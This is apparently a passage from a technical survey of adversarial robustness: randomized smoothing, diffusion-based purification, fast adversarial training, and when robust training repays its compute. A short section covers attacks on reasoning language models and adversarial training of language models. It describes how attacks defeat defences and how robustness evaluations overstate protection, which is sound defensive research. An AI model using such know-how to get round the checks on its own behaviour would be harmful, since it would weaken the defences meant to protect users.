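Votes are useful because they allow a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, established a tight guarantee for any classifier that works well on noisy pictures. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the classifier gives label A to a noisy copy of $x'$. If an attacker moves the picture by a total distance $r$, this probability can fall, but not below

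$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Label A keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, which holds for every $r$ smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

If $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up class, the sharper form is $R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the simpler formula gives a radius of 0.58. The Bayesian derivation assumed an attacker who adds random noise, but the certificate covers every change within the radius, however the attacker chooses it.

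The defender doesn't know $p_A$ and has to estimate it from a finite number of votes. In the best case, all $n$ copies get the same label, and she can then be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. For $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest radius she can certify is:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
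| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Using a thousand times as much computation makes the certified radius only 2.5 times as large. Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes much less computation, because the defender only has to find the label with the most votes. If the votes split 80 to 20, about 30 noisy copies of the image are enough for 99.9% confidence. A 60 to 40 split requires about 270. The copies can be processed in parallel, so they add little delay for the user.

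Smoothing still needs some work before deployment, since an ordinary classifier performs poorly on very noisy images. The defender can train it on noisy images. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), a survey, reports that combining smoothing with adversarial training produced larger certified radii than smoothing alone had reached. The defender can also put a denoiser in front of the classifier, which is called denoised smoothing.

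### What a fixed radius means for a large picture

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of total size up to 0.5, and no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet. Smoothing doesn't escape the curse of dimensionality, even though the formula for $R$ doesn't contain the number of pixels, because spreading the same total change over more values allows a smaller change to each. The table gives changes per value in steps of 1/255, the difference between adjacent brightness levels.

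| Picture | Values | Change per value within a radius of 0.5 | Radius needed for 4 steps per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 4.6 steps | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.3 steps | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 0.33 steps | 6.1 |

Researchers usually test ImageNet defences against changes of up to four steps per value. Certifying a radius of 6.1 with $p_A = 0.99$ would require noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, more than twice the range from black to white. Few classifiers could recognise anything in an image with that much noise.

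Higher resolution weakens the protection from smoothing only when the extra pixels carry fine detail that the classifier needs. If someone enlarges a picture to twice the width and height, each original pixel appears four times. Averaging these copies cuts the noise in half, so the classifier tolerates twice as much of it. The certified radius doubles, but so does the radius needed for a given change per value, so the protection stays the same. The 2022 survey also reports a series of negative results on smoothing and notes that Gaussian noise with the same spread in every direction can certify only a ball around the input.

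### Purification with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, to clean attacked pictures. Their method, DiffPure, leaves the classifier as it is and works in three steps:

1. Shrink the observed picture slightly and add Gaussian noise, up to a chosen time $t^*$ in the diffusion process: $x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$.
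2. Run the learned process backwards from $t^*$ to 0 in small steps of length $\Delta$: $x_{t-\Delta} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,[x_t + 2 s(x_t, t)]\,\Delta + \sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z$.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

In step 2, the network $s$ estimates the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more plausible, $\beta(t)$ sets the rate of change, and $z$ is fresh noise. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is $t^* = 0.1$. With the standard noise schedule and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32 per value, about five times the largest shift an attack can make if it is limited to eight of the 255 brightness steps.

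In an additive model with equal weights, the random shifts from the added noise mostly cancel, so the attack would still move the score about ten times as far as the noise. The reverse process therefore has to remove the attack. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures move closer together as the noise grows, but they don't establish how close the two are at $t^* = 0.1$. They also bound the distance between the purified picture and the clean one. For CIFAR-10, one term of that bound is more than 27, about eight times the total size of the largest attack, so the bound is too loose to guarantee that a picture keeps its class.

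Too much noise erases the object as well as the attack. The best $t^*$ in the experiments lay between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the kind of attack. A defender who sets $t^*$ therefore makes a rough assumption about the attacker, although the purifier never trains on attacks.

DiffPure is closer to the exact average than a point estimate, because each run ends at a different picture. Nie and colleagues describe it as sampling from

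$$p(x \mid x') = \int p(x \mid x_{t^*})\;p(x_{t^*} \mid x')\;dx_{t^*}.$$

In the example with one number, the exact origin distribution for $x' = 2$ has mean 1 and variance 0.5. If the defender adds noise of variance 1 to the input and then draws a clean value that could have produced the result, her draws have mean 1 and variance 0.75. The mean is correct, and the extra variance comes from the noise she added. She could approximate an average by purifying the picture several times, but this multiplies the computation by the number of runs.

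Even one run of DiffPure is slow, because it has to evaluate the diffusion network many times in sequence. With steps of 0.001, it needs 100 evaluations at $t^* = 0.1$ and 150 at $t^* = 0.15$, the setting for ImageNet. On an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor from 2017, this raised the time per picture from 0.055 to 10.56 seconds for CIFAR-10 and from 0.062 to 17.14 seconds for ImageNet. Nie and colleagues concede that the method is unsuitable for real-time tasks. They add that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, which leaves the defence vulnerable to colour changes.

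### Purifiers that take fewer steps

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) later cut the time by using a diffusion model that needs only 29 steps. It adds more noise than DiffPure does, and during the reverse process it pulls the picture towards a random target near the observed picture. The target is far enough away to keep the attack from returning, but close enough to keep the object the same.

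Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, use distillation, which trains a network to reach a slower model's result in a few steps instead of many. The network works on a compressed representation of the image and uses a map of the image's edges as a guide to the details.

| Purifier | Seconds per ImageNet picture | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 17.14 (V100) | Nie and colleagues |
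| DiffPure | 4.13 (H100) | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DiffPure | about 53 | Huang and colleagues |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, eight runs | 46.98 (H100) | Nguyen and colleagues |
| NADD | 1.08 (H100) | Nguyen and colleagues |
| OSCP, another distilled purifier | about 0.8 | Huang and colleagues |
| DBLP | about 0.2 | Huang and colleagues |

The three figures for DiffPure differ by a factor of 13, so only comparisons within one group's measurements are very informative. NADD is about four times as fast as DiffPure, and DBLP about 265 times as fast. A car at 30 metres per second covers more than 500 metres during DiffPure's original 17 seconds, 32 metres while NADD runs and 6 metres while DBLP runs. Purification has become practical for uploaded photographs and is getting close to practical for driving.

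DBLP is fast partly because it does some of the work in advance, during training. Its training attacks each picture with 100 steps of PGD to fool a particular ResNet-50 classifier, and teaches the network to return the clean picture. With 20,000 updates of four pictures each, this takes eight million attack steps. As with the inference network trained on simulated attacks, the defender has to choose in advance which attacks to train against.

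Both groups report record robust accuracy. NADD reached 44.23% on ImageNet against AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to four steps. Nguyen and colleagues call this a record even when adversarially trained networks are included. Yet Huang and colleagues list two such networks with 57.7% and 59.6% under the same attack and limit. Those networks use ConvNeXt-L, a larger and more modern design, so the record can hold only among comparable classifiers. For DBLP, Huang and colleagues report 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 74.8% on ImageNet.

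### How the figures fell under stronger tests

A purifier's accuracy depends heavily on whether the attack accounts for the purifier. Nie and colleagues illustrate this by testing DiffPure in several ways. An attack can target the classifier alone, use only the system's outputs, approximate the purifier's gradients, or compute gradients through the whole system.

| Test of DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
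|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.0% | 67.8% |
| Attack on the classifier alone | 89.6% | 67.0% |
| Attack that uses only the answers | 85.4% | 62.9% |
| Approximate gradients | 81.4% | – |
| AutoAttack through the whole system | 70.6% | 40.9% |

On ImageNet, accuracy under attack is 26 percentage points lower when the attack goes through the whole system, including the purifier. The defence looks almost perfect against an attacker who ignores the purifier.

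The last row was itself too favourable. Computing gradients through a hundred random steps takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. They checked it on a simple case with a known answer and found that the error shrank with the step size. They also found that an attack without gradients did worse than AutoAttack, and argued that it would have done better if DiffPure merely hid its gradients. But Lee and Kim re-examined such tests in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, found that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy. *DiffAttack* (2023) similarly attributed the failure of general-purpose attacks on diffusion purifiers to unstable gradients, high memory use and randomness, and an attack designed around these problems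 succeeded.

In Huang and colleagues' table of CIFAR-10 results, two purifiers have much lower accuracy under attack than earlier papers indicated. The table lists DiffPure with a large classifier at 42.2%, whereas the original paper implies about 71%. It lists an earlier purifier by Yoon and colleagues at 37.7%, whereas Nie and colleagues had quoted 70.0% with a smaller classifier. The table doesn't explain these gaps. Stronger tests are the likely reason, though differences in settings may contribute.

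When Nie and colleagues replaced DiffPure's random reverse process with a deterministic one, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They concluded that randomness protects the classifier. The later figure of 42.2% is close to 39.9%, which suggests that much of this protection worked only against that particular test. However, the two figures come from different classifiers, so their closeness is weak evidence at best.

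Purification keeps one clear advantage after these corrections. Huang and colleagues compare defences on CIFAR-10 under three limits on the attack: the largest change to any value, the sum of all changes, and the total distance. The adversarially trained network had trained on attacks under the first limit.

| Defence | Clean | Largest change | Sum of changes | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
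| Adversarial training (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| DBLP | 94.8% | 58.4% | 64.4% | 59.4% |

Adversarial training protects far better than purification against the attack used in training but far worse against others, so a defender who can't predict the form of the attack has a good reason to purify. She can also combine the two. Nie and colleagues found that purifying the inputs of an adversarially trained classifier made it more robust.

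The newest figures, for DBLP, may also be too high. On ImageNet, AutoAttack lowered its accuracy only from 78.0% to 74.8%. DiffPure's accuracy fell similarly little when the attack targeted only the classifier, and the main text of the DBLP paper doesn't state whether its attacks went through the purifier. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most eight steps, DBLP's accuracy was 74.2% under PGD but 63.0% under Diff-PGD, an attack that involves a diffusion model. Until someone attacks the whole system, 74.8% is better treated as an upper limit on its accuracy under attack.

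NADD's evaluation is more careful. Its short reverse process makes exact gradients feasible, and the attacks averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. Nguyen and colleagues say their gains don't depend on hiding gradients, but they conjecture that extra noise helps by misleading attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, an attacker who averages over more runs might lower accuracy further. Under this kind of limit, DiffPure's accuracy stopped falling at five runs, but NADD is noisier, so 20 may not be enough.

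### Why a slow defence is hard to test

A rigorous test runs the defence many times for every picture. Nguyen and colleagues' protocol for CIFAR-10 uses 200 attack steps with 20 purifications each, or 4,000 per picture. At DiffPure's 10.56 seconds per purification, this takes almost 12 hours for one picture and 250 days for 512 pictures on a single V100, not counting the time to compute gradients. Processing pictures in batches shortens this considerably, but the test still takes thousands of times as much computation as normal use.

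To save computation, Nie and colleagues tested robustness on 512 pictures instead of the full test sets. With a sample this small, an accuracy near 41% or 71% has a standard error of about two percentage points. NADD's lead over the previous best purifier on ImageNet is 2.07 points, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a test of that size. The protocol also uses only 20 attack steps per picture on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, so the test is weaker for the larger pictures. Even this shorter attack requires 400 purifications per picture, which take more than five hours with Lee and Kim's eight-run method and about seven minutes with NADD.

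A defence that takes a lot of compute to run can therefore look robust partly because nobody has enough compute to attack it properly. Real attackers face the same obstacle, which gives some protection, but a determined attacker needs to fool the system only once and can spend a month on a single picture. Fast purifiers are also faster to attack, and their reported accuracy will be more trustworthy once other groups have tried to break them. Smoothing avoids this problem within its small radius because its certificate also covers untried attacks.

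### Reasoning models that compute longer

Language models that reason before they answer offer a different way to use computation on each query. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer while under attack. More reasoning made the models more robust across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attack's success rate tended towards zero, though there were important exceptions. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks, and the extra reasoning did not depend on the form of the attack. Unlike purification or smoothing, the method does not model the original input, so the theory of averaging over origins does not predict when it should work.

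Later work narrows the claim. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but when the intermediate reasoning was accessible from outside, longer reasoning made the models consistently less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when the model is already fairly robust, and proposes that it helps more the closer the parts of an attacked input are to the training data. If so, even light training on attacked data makes extra computation more effective on every later query.

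## When does robust training repay its cost?

Adversarial training does nearly all its extra computation before deployment, so the average added per image falls as the classifier processes more images. To calculate after how many images it uses less computation in total than a defence in operation, the defender first needs to know how much it adds to training.

### The price of the attack steps

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass, so an attack with $T$ steps makes each training update take about $T + 1$ times as much computation. In the paper's CIFAR-10 timings, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with seven-step attacks took 5,418, which is 6.9 times as long and close to the predicted eight.

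The count is a little too high, because an attack step skips the gradient for the weights. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, an attack step takes about two and a weight update about three. Training with ten attack steps per update therefore takes (10 × 2 + 3)/3, or about 7.7, times as much computation as ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the factor at nine for a recipe that also trains on the clean copy of each image.

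Shafahi and colleagues tried to remove this overhead by using every backward pass twice. While the software computes the gradient for the weights, it can also get the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra computation, so it updates the weights and the attack at the same time. One such update is only a one-step attack, so to strengthen it, the software trains on the same batch of pictures $m$ times in a row, and the attack takes another step each time. The software then goes through the dataset $1/m$ as many times, which keeps the total number of passes the same. The accuracies under attack are for 20-step PGD with ten restarts.

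| Training on CIFAR-10 | Minutes | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| "Free", eight repeats | 785 | 86.0% | 46.3% |
| Seven-step attacks | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.5% |

On ImageNet, "free" training took two days on four GPUs and reached 40% accuracy against PGD attacks. Two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs for adversarial training on the same data.

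But by then ordinary training had become much faster. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) borrowed two techniques from a fast-training competition: a learning rate that rises and falls once during the run, and lower-precision arithmetic. They also returned to the one-step attack, but started it from a random point in the allowed region. The table gives the minutes each method needed to reach 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks that could change each pixel value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps.

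| Method | Original recipe | With the fast techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-step attacks | 4,966 | 17.5 |
| "Free" training | 674 | 17.4 |
| One step from a random start | – | 6.3 |

The original recipes used different networks, so the techniques don't account for all of the time saved. Still, most of the drop from days to minutes had little to do with the attack. Replacing seven attack steps with one cut training time only by a further factor of 2.8, and it lowered accuracy under attack. In longer runs, seven-step training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the best one-step version reached 46.1% in 12.

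### A sudden collapse

Researchers had long dismissed one-step training because it often produced networks that resisted only one-step attacks. Wong and colleagues found that the result depended on where the attack started and how large its step was. When the attack started at the clean picture, the network ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. A random start raised this to 44%, and a slightly larger step to 46%, but a step twice the allowed change brought it back to 0%. In this failure, which they named catastrophic overfitting, the network suddenly loses its robustness to PGD but still resists the one-step attack it trains on.

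Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that the collapse also affects training with random starts and "free" training, and that stopping the run early leaves a mediocre network. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences in gradient direction between neighbouring points, because a single step is a good attack only if the gradient stays roughly the same along the way. GradAlign prevents the collapse but slows training, because it requires differentiating through a gradient.

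Later methods were designed to use less computation. *SORA* (2026) groups many of them by strategy, such as adding more random noise or adapting the step size during training. According to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), the noise-based method N-FGSM uses stronger noise and no longer clips the result.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the collapse to attacked pictures on which the loss has gone down instead of up. A few of these appear beforehand, and the thesis reports that penalising them prevents the collapse with negligible extra computation. This may not hold on harder data. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) lists a mean accuracy of 8.7% and a standard deviation of 11.7 points for a version of the method on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced set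 of ImageNet pictures. With three runs, these figures are possible only if two runs ended below 5%.

Pan also recorded a collapse by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean pictures rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in small steps from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. Along this path the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Gradient descent follows the training loss, so almost nothing pushed the weights back.

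The running average of the weights remained robust throughout, so Pan tests the network after every pass through the data and resets the weights to that average if accuracy under PGD has dropped more than eight points below its best. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of ten delayed the reset by one pass and led to a final accuracy of 7.9%.

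There is little evidence that this remedy works. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs without it collapsed, while none of the four runs with it did, but in three of those four the remedy was never triggered. Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

Estimates of training time should include these failed runs. A run of Pan's method takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for multi-step training. If half the runs collapsed, the defender would need two on average, which would take about as long as one run of multi-step training.

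### How close cheap training comes

The published methods are hard to compare because they use different networks, schedules and data. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) therefore retrained more than twenty of them under the same conditions, without extra data. The table shows training time in minutes and accuracy under AutoAttack, again with changes of up to eight brightness steps.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Minutes | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
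|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 | 19.8% | 476 |
| LIET (one step) | 50.0% | 43 | 19.9% | 191 |
| GradAlign (one step) | 48.0% | 94 | 17.9% | 599 |
| N-FGSM (one step) | 47.8% | 32 | 18.8% | 136 |
| One step from a random start | 43.1% | 32 | 16.3% | 135 |

LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information from the training attack, comes within half a point of multi-step training on CIFAR-10 and takes 37% as long. GradAlign takes longer than multi-step training on the larger images, so there is no longer a reason to use it there. Averaging the weights may give the most improvement for the time it adds. It raised the accuracy under attack of multi-step training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5% and lengthened the run by about 1%.

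### Mistakes on clean pictures

The defender also pays for robustness with errors when nobody is attacking. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, seven-step training lowered clean accuracy from 95.0% to 87.3% and raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 45.5%. If attackers alter a share $a$ of the pictures, robust training gives more correct answers overall when

$$a > \frac{0.950 - 0.873}{(0.950 - 0.873) + 0.455} \approx 15\%.$$

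Few systems face that many attacks. But mistakes on attacked pictures may do much more harm. If each counts a hundred times as much as a mistake on a clean picture, the threshold falls to 0.17% of pictures, or about one in 600.

On harder tasks, attackers must alter a larger share of the pictures before robust training gives more correct answers than ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, that share is 46%, because seven-step training lowered clean accuracy from 78.8% to 59.9% and reached only 22.5% under PGD. Larger networks and more data reduce the share. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10 has 93.7% accuracy on clean pictures and 73.7% under AutoAttack, so it gives more correct answers than even an ordinary network with perfect accuracy on clean pictures once attackers alter 8% of the pictures.

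These thresholds apply only to attacks like those used in training, since robust networks can fail under a different limit on changes to the image, as they did in Huang and colleagues' comparison. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* similarly reports that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50 networks with structural variations of a picture but not with changes of colour.

### What more computation buys

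Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with the size of the network and the amount of data. They trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 and on synthetic pictures of the same kind, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula that researchers also use for language models:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that remains no matter how large $N$ and $D$ become. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Bartoldson and colleagues let $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, because poor images limit how much extra data can help.

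According to the fit, the defender should increase the network and the data at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, both should be about three times as large. Earlier record holders were too large for their data. With the same training computation as the previous record holder, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point more. It also took less than a third of the computation per query, because the previous record holder had 267 million weights.

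The best network reaches 73.7% accuracy under attack, and training it on 500 million images took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Training a ResNet-18 against ten-step attacks for 100 passes over the 50,000 real images takes roughly $10^{17}$ operations and yields about 50%. The extra 23 points thus took around ten thousand times as much computation.

Further gains would take far more computation. The fit predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, and that getting there would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. The test itself partly explains this limit. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network got wrong. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, they concluded that 727 no longer showed the labelled object clearly, and some of these clearly showed something else. If people labelled correctly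 every picture that the network did, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. This estimate rests on three people and one dataset of small pictures, but it suggests that a defender who aims for 100% accuracy under this attack is partly training the network to reproduce wrong labels.

Gains appear to be slow in other settings too. In *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that researchers working on large language models and vision-language models (which take both pictures and text) discuss whether making them robust is practical.

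*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training language models of different sizes needed to keep attacks on a spam classifier from succeeding more than 10% of the time. Larger models needed less relative to the computation used in their original training. When the training used a weaker attack that inserts random words or word fragments, no model reached the target. If the same pattern held for image classifiers, robust training would add relatively little to the computation needed to train a large model, but a defender couldn't save computation by training against weak attacks.

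### The break-even number of queries

Suppose robust training costs $C_T$ before deployment and $c_T$ per query, and a defence in operation costs $C_O$ and $c_O$. After $Q$ queries the totals are $C_T + Q\,c_T$ and $C_O + Q\,c_O$. They are equal at

$$Q^{*} = \frac{C_T - C_O}{c_O - c_T},$$

the extra training cost divided by the difference in cost per query. Beyond this number, robust training is cheaper.

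For example, suppose the defender trains on 50,000 pictures for 100 rounds with ten attack steps. If one unit is the computation for a forward pass, and each attack step's forward and backward passes together take three units, the attacks add 50,000 × 100 × 10 × 3 = 150 million units. Robust training makes up for this extra computation after 150,000 queries if the alternative defence adds 1,000 units to every query, and after 3 million if it adds 50. A website that classifies one picture per second reaches these totals in less than two days and five weeks, respectively. Counting two units per attack step is more accurate and lowers these numbers by a third.

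| Training attacks | Extra units | Break-even at 1,000 per query | Break-even at 50 per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 50,000 pictures, 100 rounds | 15 million | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| Ten steps, 50,000 pictures, 100 rounds | 150 million | 150,000 | 3 million |
| Ten steps, 500 million pictures, one round | 15 billion | 15 million | 300 million |

Measured times give a much lower break-even point for the slowest online defences. In Arce and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, simulated attacks added 2.2 milliseconds to each training batch, while the online defence added about 2.5 seconds to each query. If training takes 50,000 batches, the attacks add 110 seconds in total, which is less than the online defence adds over 45 digits.

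Wong and colleagues' one-step training on ImageNet photographs took 12.1 hours on four processors, or about 175,000 processor-seconds. Even if the defender attributes all of that time to the defence, DiffPure uses as much after cleaning about 10,000 pictures at 17 seconds each. A distilled purifier that takes 0.2 seconds per picture uses as much after about 870,000. These times come from different processors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

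Robust training and purification also don't protect equally well. Wong and colleagues' network had 30% accuracy under PGD with changes of up to four brightness steps, and 55% on clean pictures. The figures reported for the purifiers are higher, though some may not hold up under stronger tests. Getting more protection from robust training requires a longer run and probably a larger network, both of which raise $c_T$. If the robust network is so large that a query takes as much compute as purifying the picture and classifying it with a small network, the denominator is zero and robust training never repays its cost.

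She can also use more computation in training so that each query needs less. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the best size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation. For training on 500 million pictures at 27 units each, the extra 10% is 1.35 billion units. The smaller network saves half a unit per query, so it makes up for the extra training after 2.7 billion queries. It also runs faster and takes up less memory from the first query, which may be the better reason to choose it.

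### Delay and peak load

The formula gives all computation equal weight, whether it happens overnight or while a user waits. If a defence in operation would cause too much delay, robust training can be worth the extra computation even if the defender never reaches the break-even point.

Peak load also matters, because it determines how many processors a service needs. The ordinary classifier takes 0.062 seconds per picture on a V100 processor, so a service that receives ten pictures per second needs less than one. With DiffPure, it needs more than 170, and most stand idle when traffic is low. An attacker can increase the load by sending harmless pictures in bulk, because DiffPure does as much computation on each of them as on a real attack.

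### Attackers who change their methods

The break-even calculation also assumes that the classifier won't need retraining. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, agrees with Naveiro and colleagues that game-theoretic defences assume too much knowledge of the attacker. Without that knowledge, the defender's model of the attacker is an informed guess, and she must be able to replace it.

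Phishing, in which criminals pose as a bank or an employer to steal passwords, is a good example. Suppose a filter accounts for senders who add harmless words, but they start misspelling the bank's name instead. If the filter infers the original version of each message as it arrives, the defender updates the simulated attacker, and the change applies from the next message. The classifier, which was trained on clean mail, doesn't need to change. If she trained the filter on simulated attacks instead, she has to simulate the new ones, retrain the filter and test it before the new version can protect anyone.

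A retraining run that the new attack makes necessary is an extra cost in full, including the ordinary weight updates. In the example with ten attack steps, this comes to 50,000 × 100 × 11 × 3 = 165 million units. Robust training is then cheaper only if enough queries arrive before the next change:

| Time between retraining runs | Queries per day needed, at 1,000 units each | Queries per day needed, at 50 units each |
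|---|---|---|
| One year | 450 | 9,000 |
| 30 days | 5,500 | 110,000 |
| One week | 24,000 | 470,000 |
| One day | 165,000 | 3.3 million |

If ten passes over the data are enough to adapt the existing network, all these numbers fall by a factor of ten. The defender would have to check that the network still resists the old attacks, since attackers can reuse them.

Replacing the attacker model is harder for images than in the phishing example. The sampler that makes replacement easiest is intractable for images, and a network that infers originals needs retraining, just like a robust classifier. The attacker model can also be replaced in the estimators that compare $x'$ with stored training pictures, but a defender who computed the attacked versions in advance has to recompute them. This still takes far fewer simulated attacks than a full training run. DiffPure and smoothing contain no detailed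 attacker model, so a new attack may require only a different amount of noise, or it may defeat them altogether.

### Using both defences

Training robustly and also purifying every picture always takes more computation than robust training alone, however many queries the classifier handles. The combination is therefore worthwhile only if it protects better. Nie and colleagues found that purification made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, which is a reason to consider combining them where mistakes have very serious consequences.

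The two methods can also be combined. In AToP (Lin and colleagues, 2024), the classifier's gradients guide the purifier towards images that the classifier labels with confidence, according to Arce and colleagues. This may preserve details that the classifier needs, but it makes the purifier specific to one classifier, and a confident label can still be wrong.

The computation needed for adversarial fine-tuning depends mainly on how many passes the purifier takes, because training has to differentiate through all of them. With ten attack steps and one update, a single-pass purifier needs 11 pairs of forward and backward passes per training picture. A diffusion purifier with 100 steps needs 1,100, or 55 million to train once on each of 50,000 pictures. Adversarial fine-tuning is therefore much more practical for fast purifiers.

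Even long training can soon save more time than it takes if it removes enough work from each query. Training the distilled purifier DBLP takes eight million attack steps, or about 22 hours at an assumed ten milliseconds each, not counting the training updates. By its developers' measurements, DBLP then saves about 53 seconds per picture compared with DiffPure, so it makes up the time spent on attack steps after about 1,500 pictures.

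Vision-language models can combine some robust training with extra computation on each query, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports large gains in robustness from relatively little extra computation. Some experiments lengthened the prompt instead of the model's reasoning, which avoids the risk of exposing that reasoning to an attacker. The tests covered mostly smaller models, and the adversarial training behind the gains can lower performance on ordinary data.
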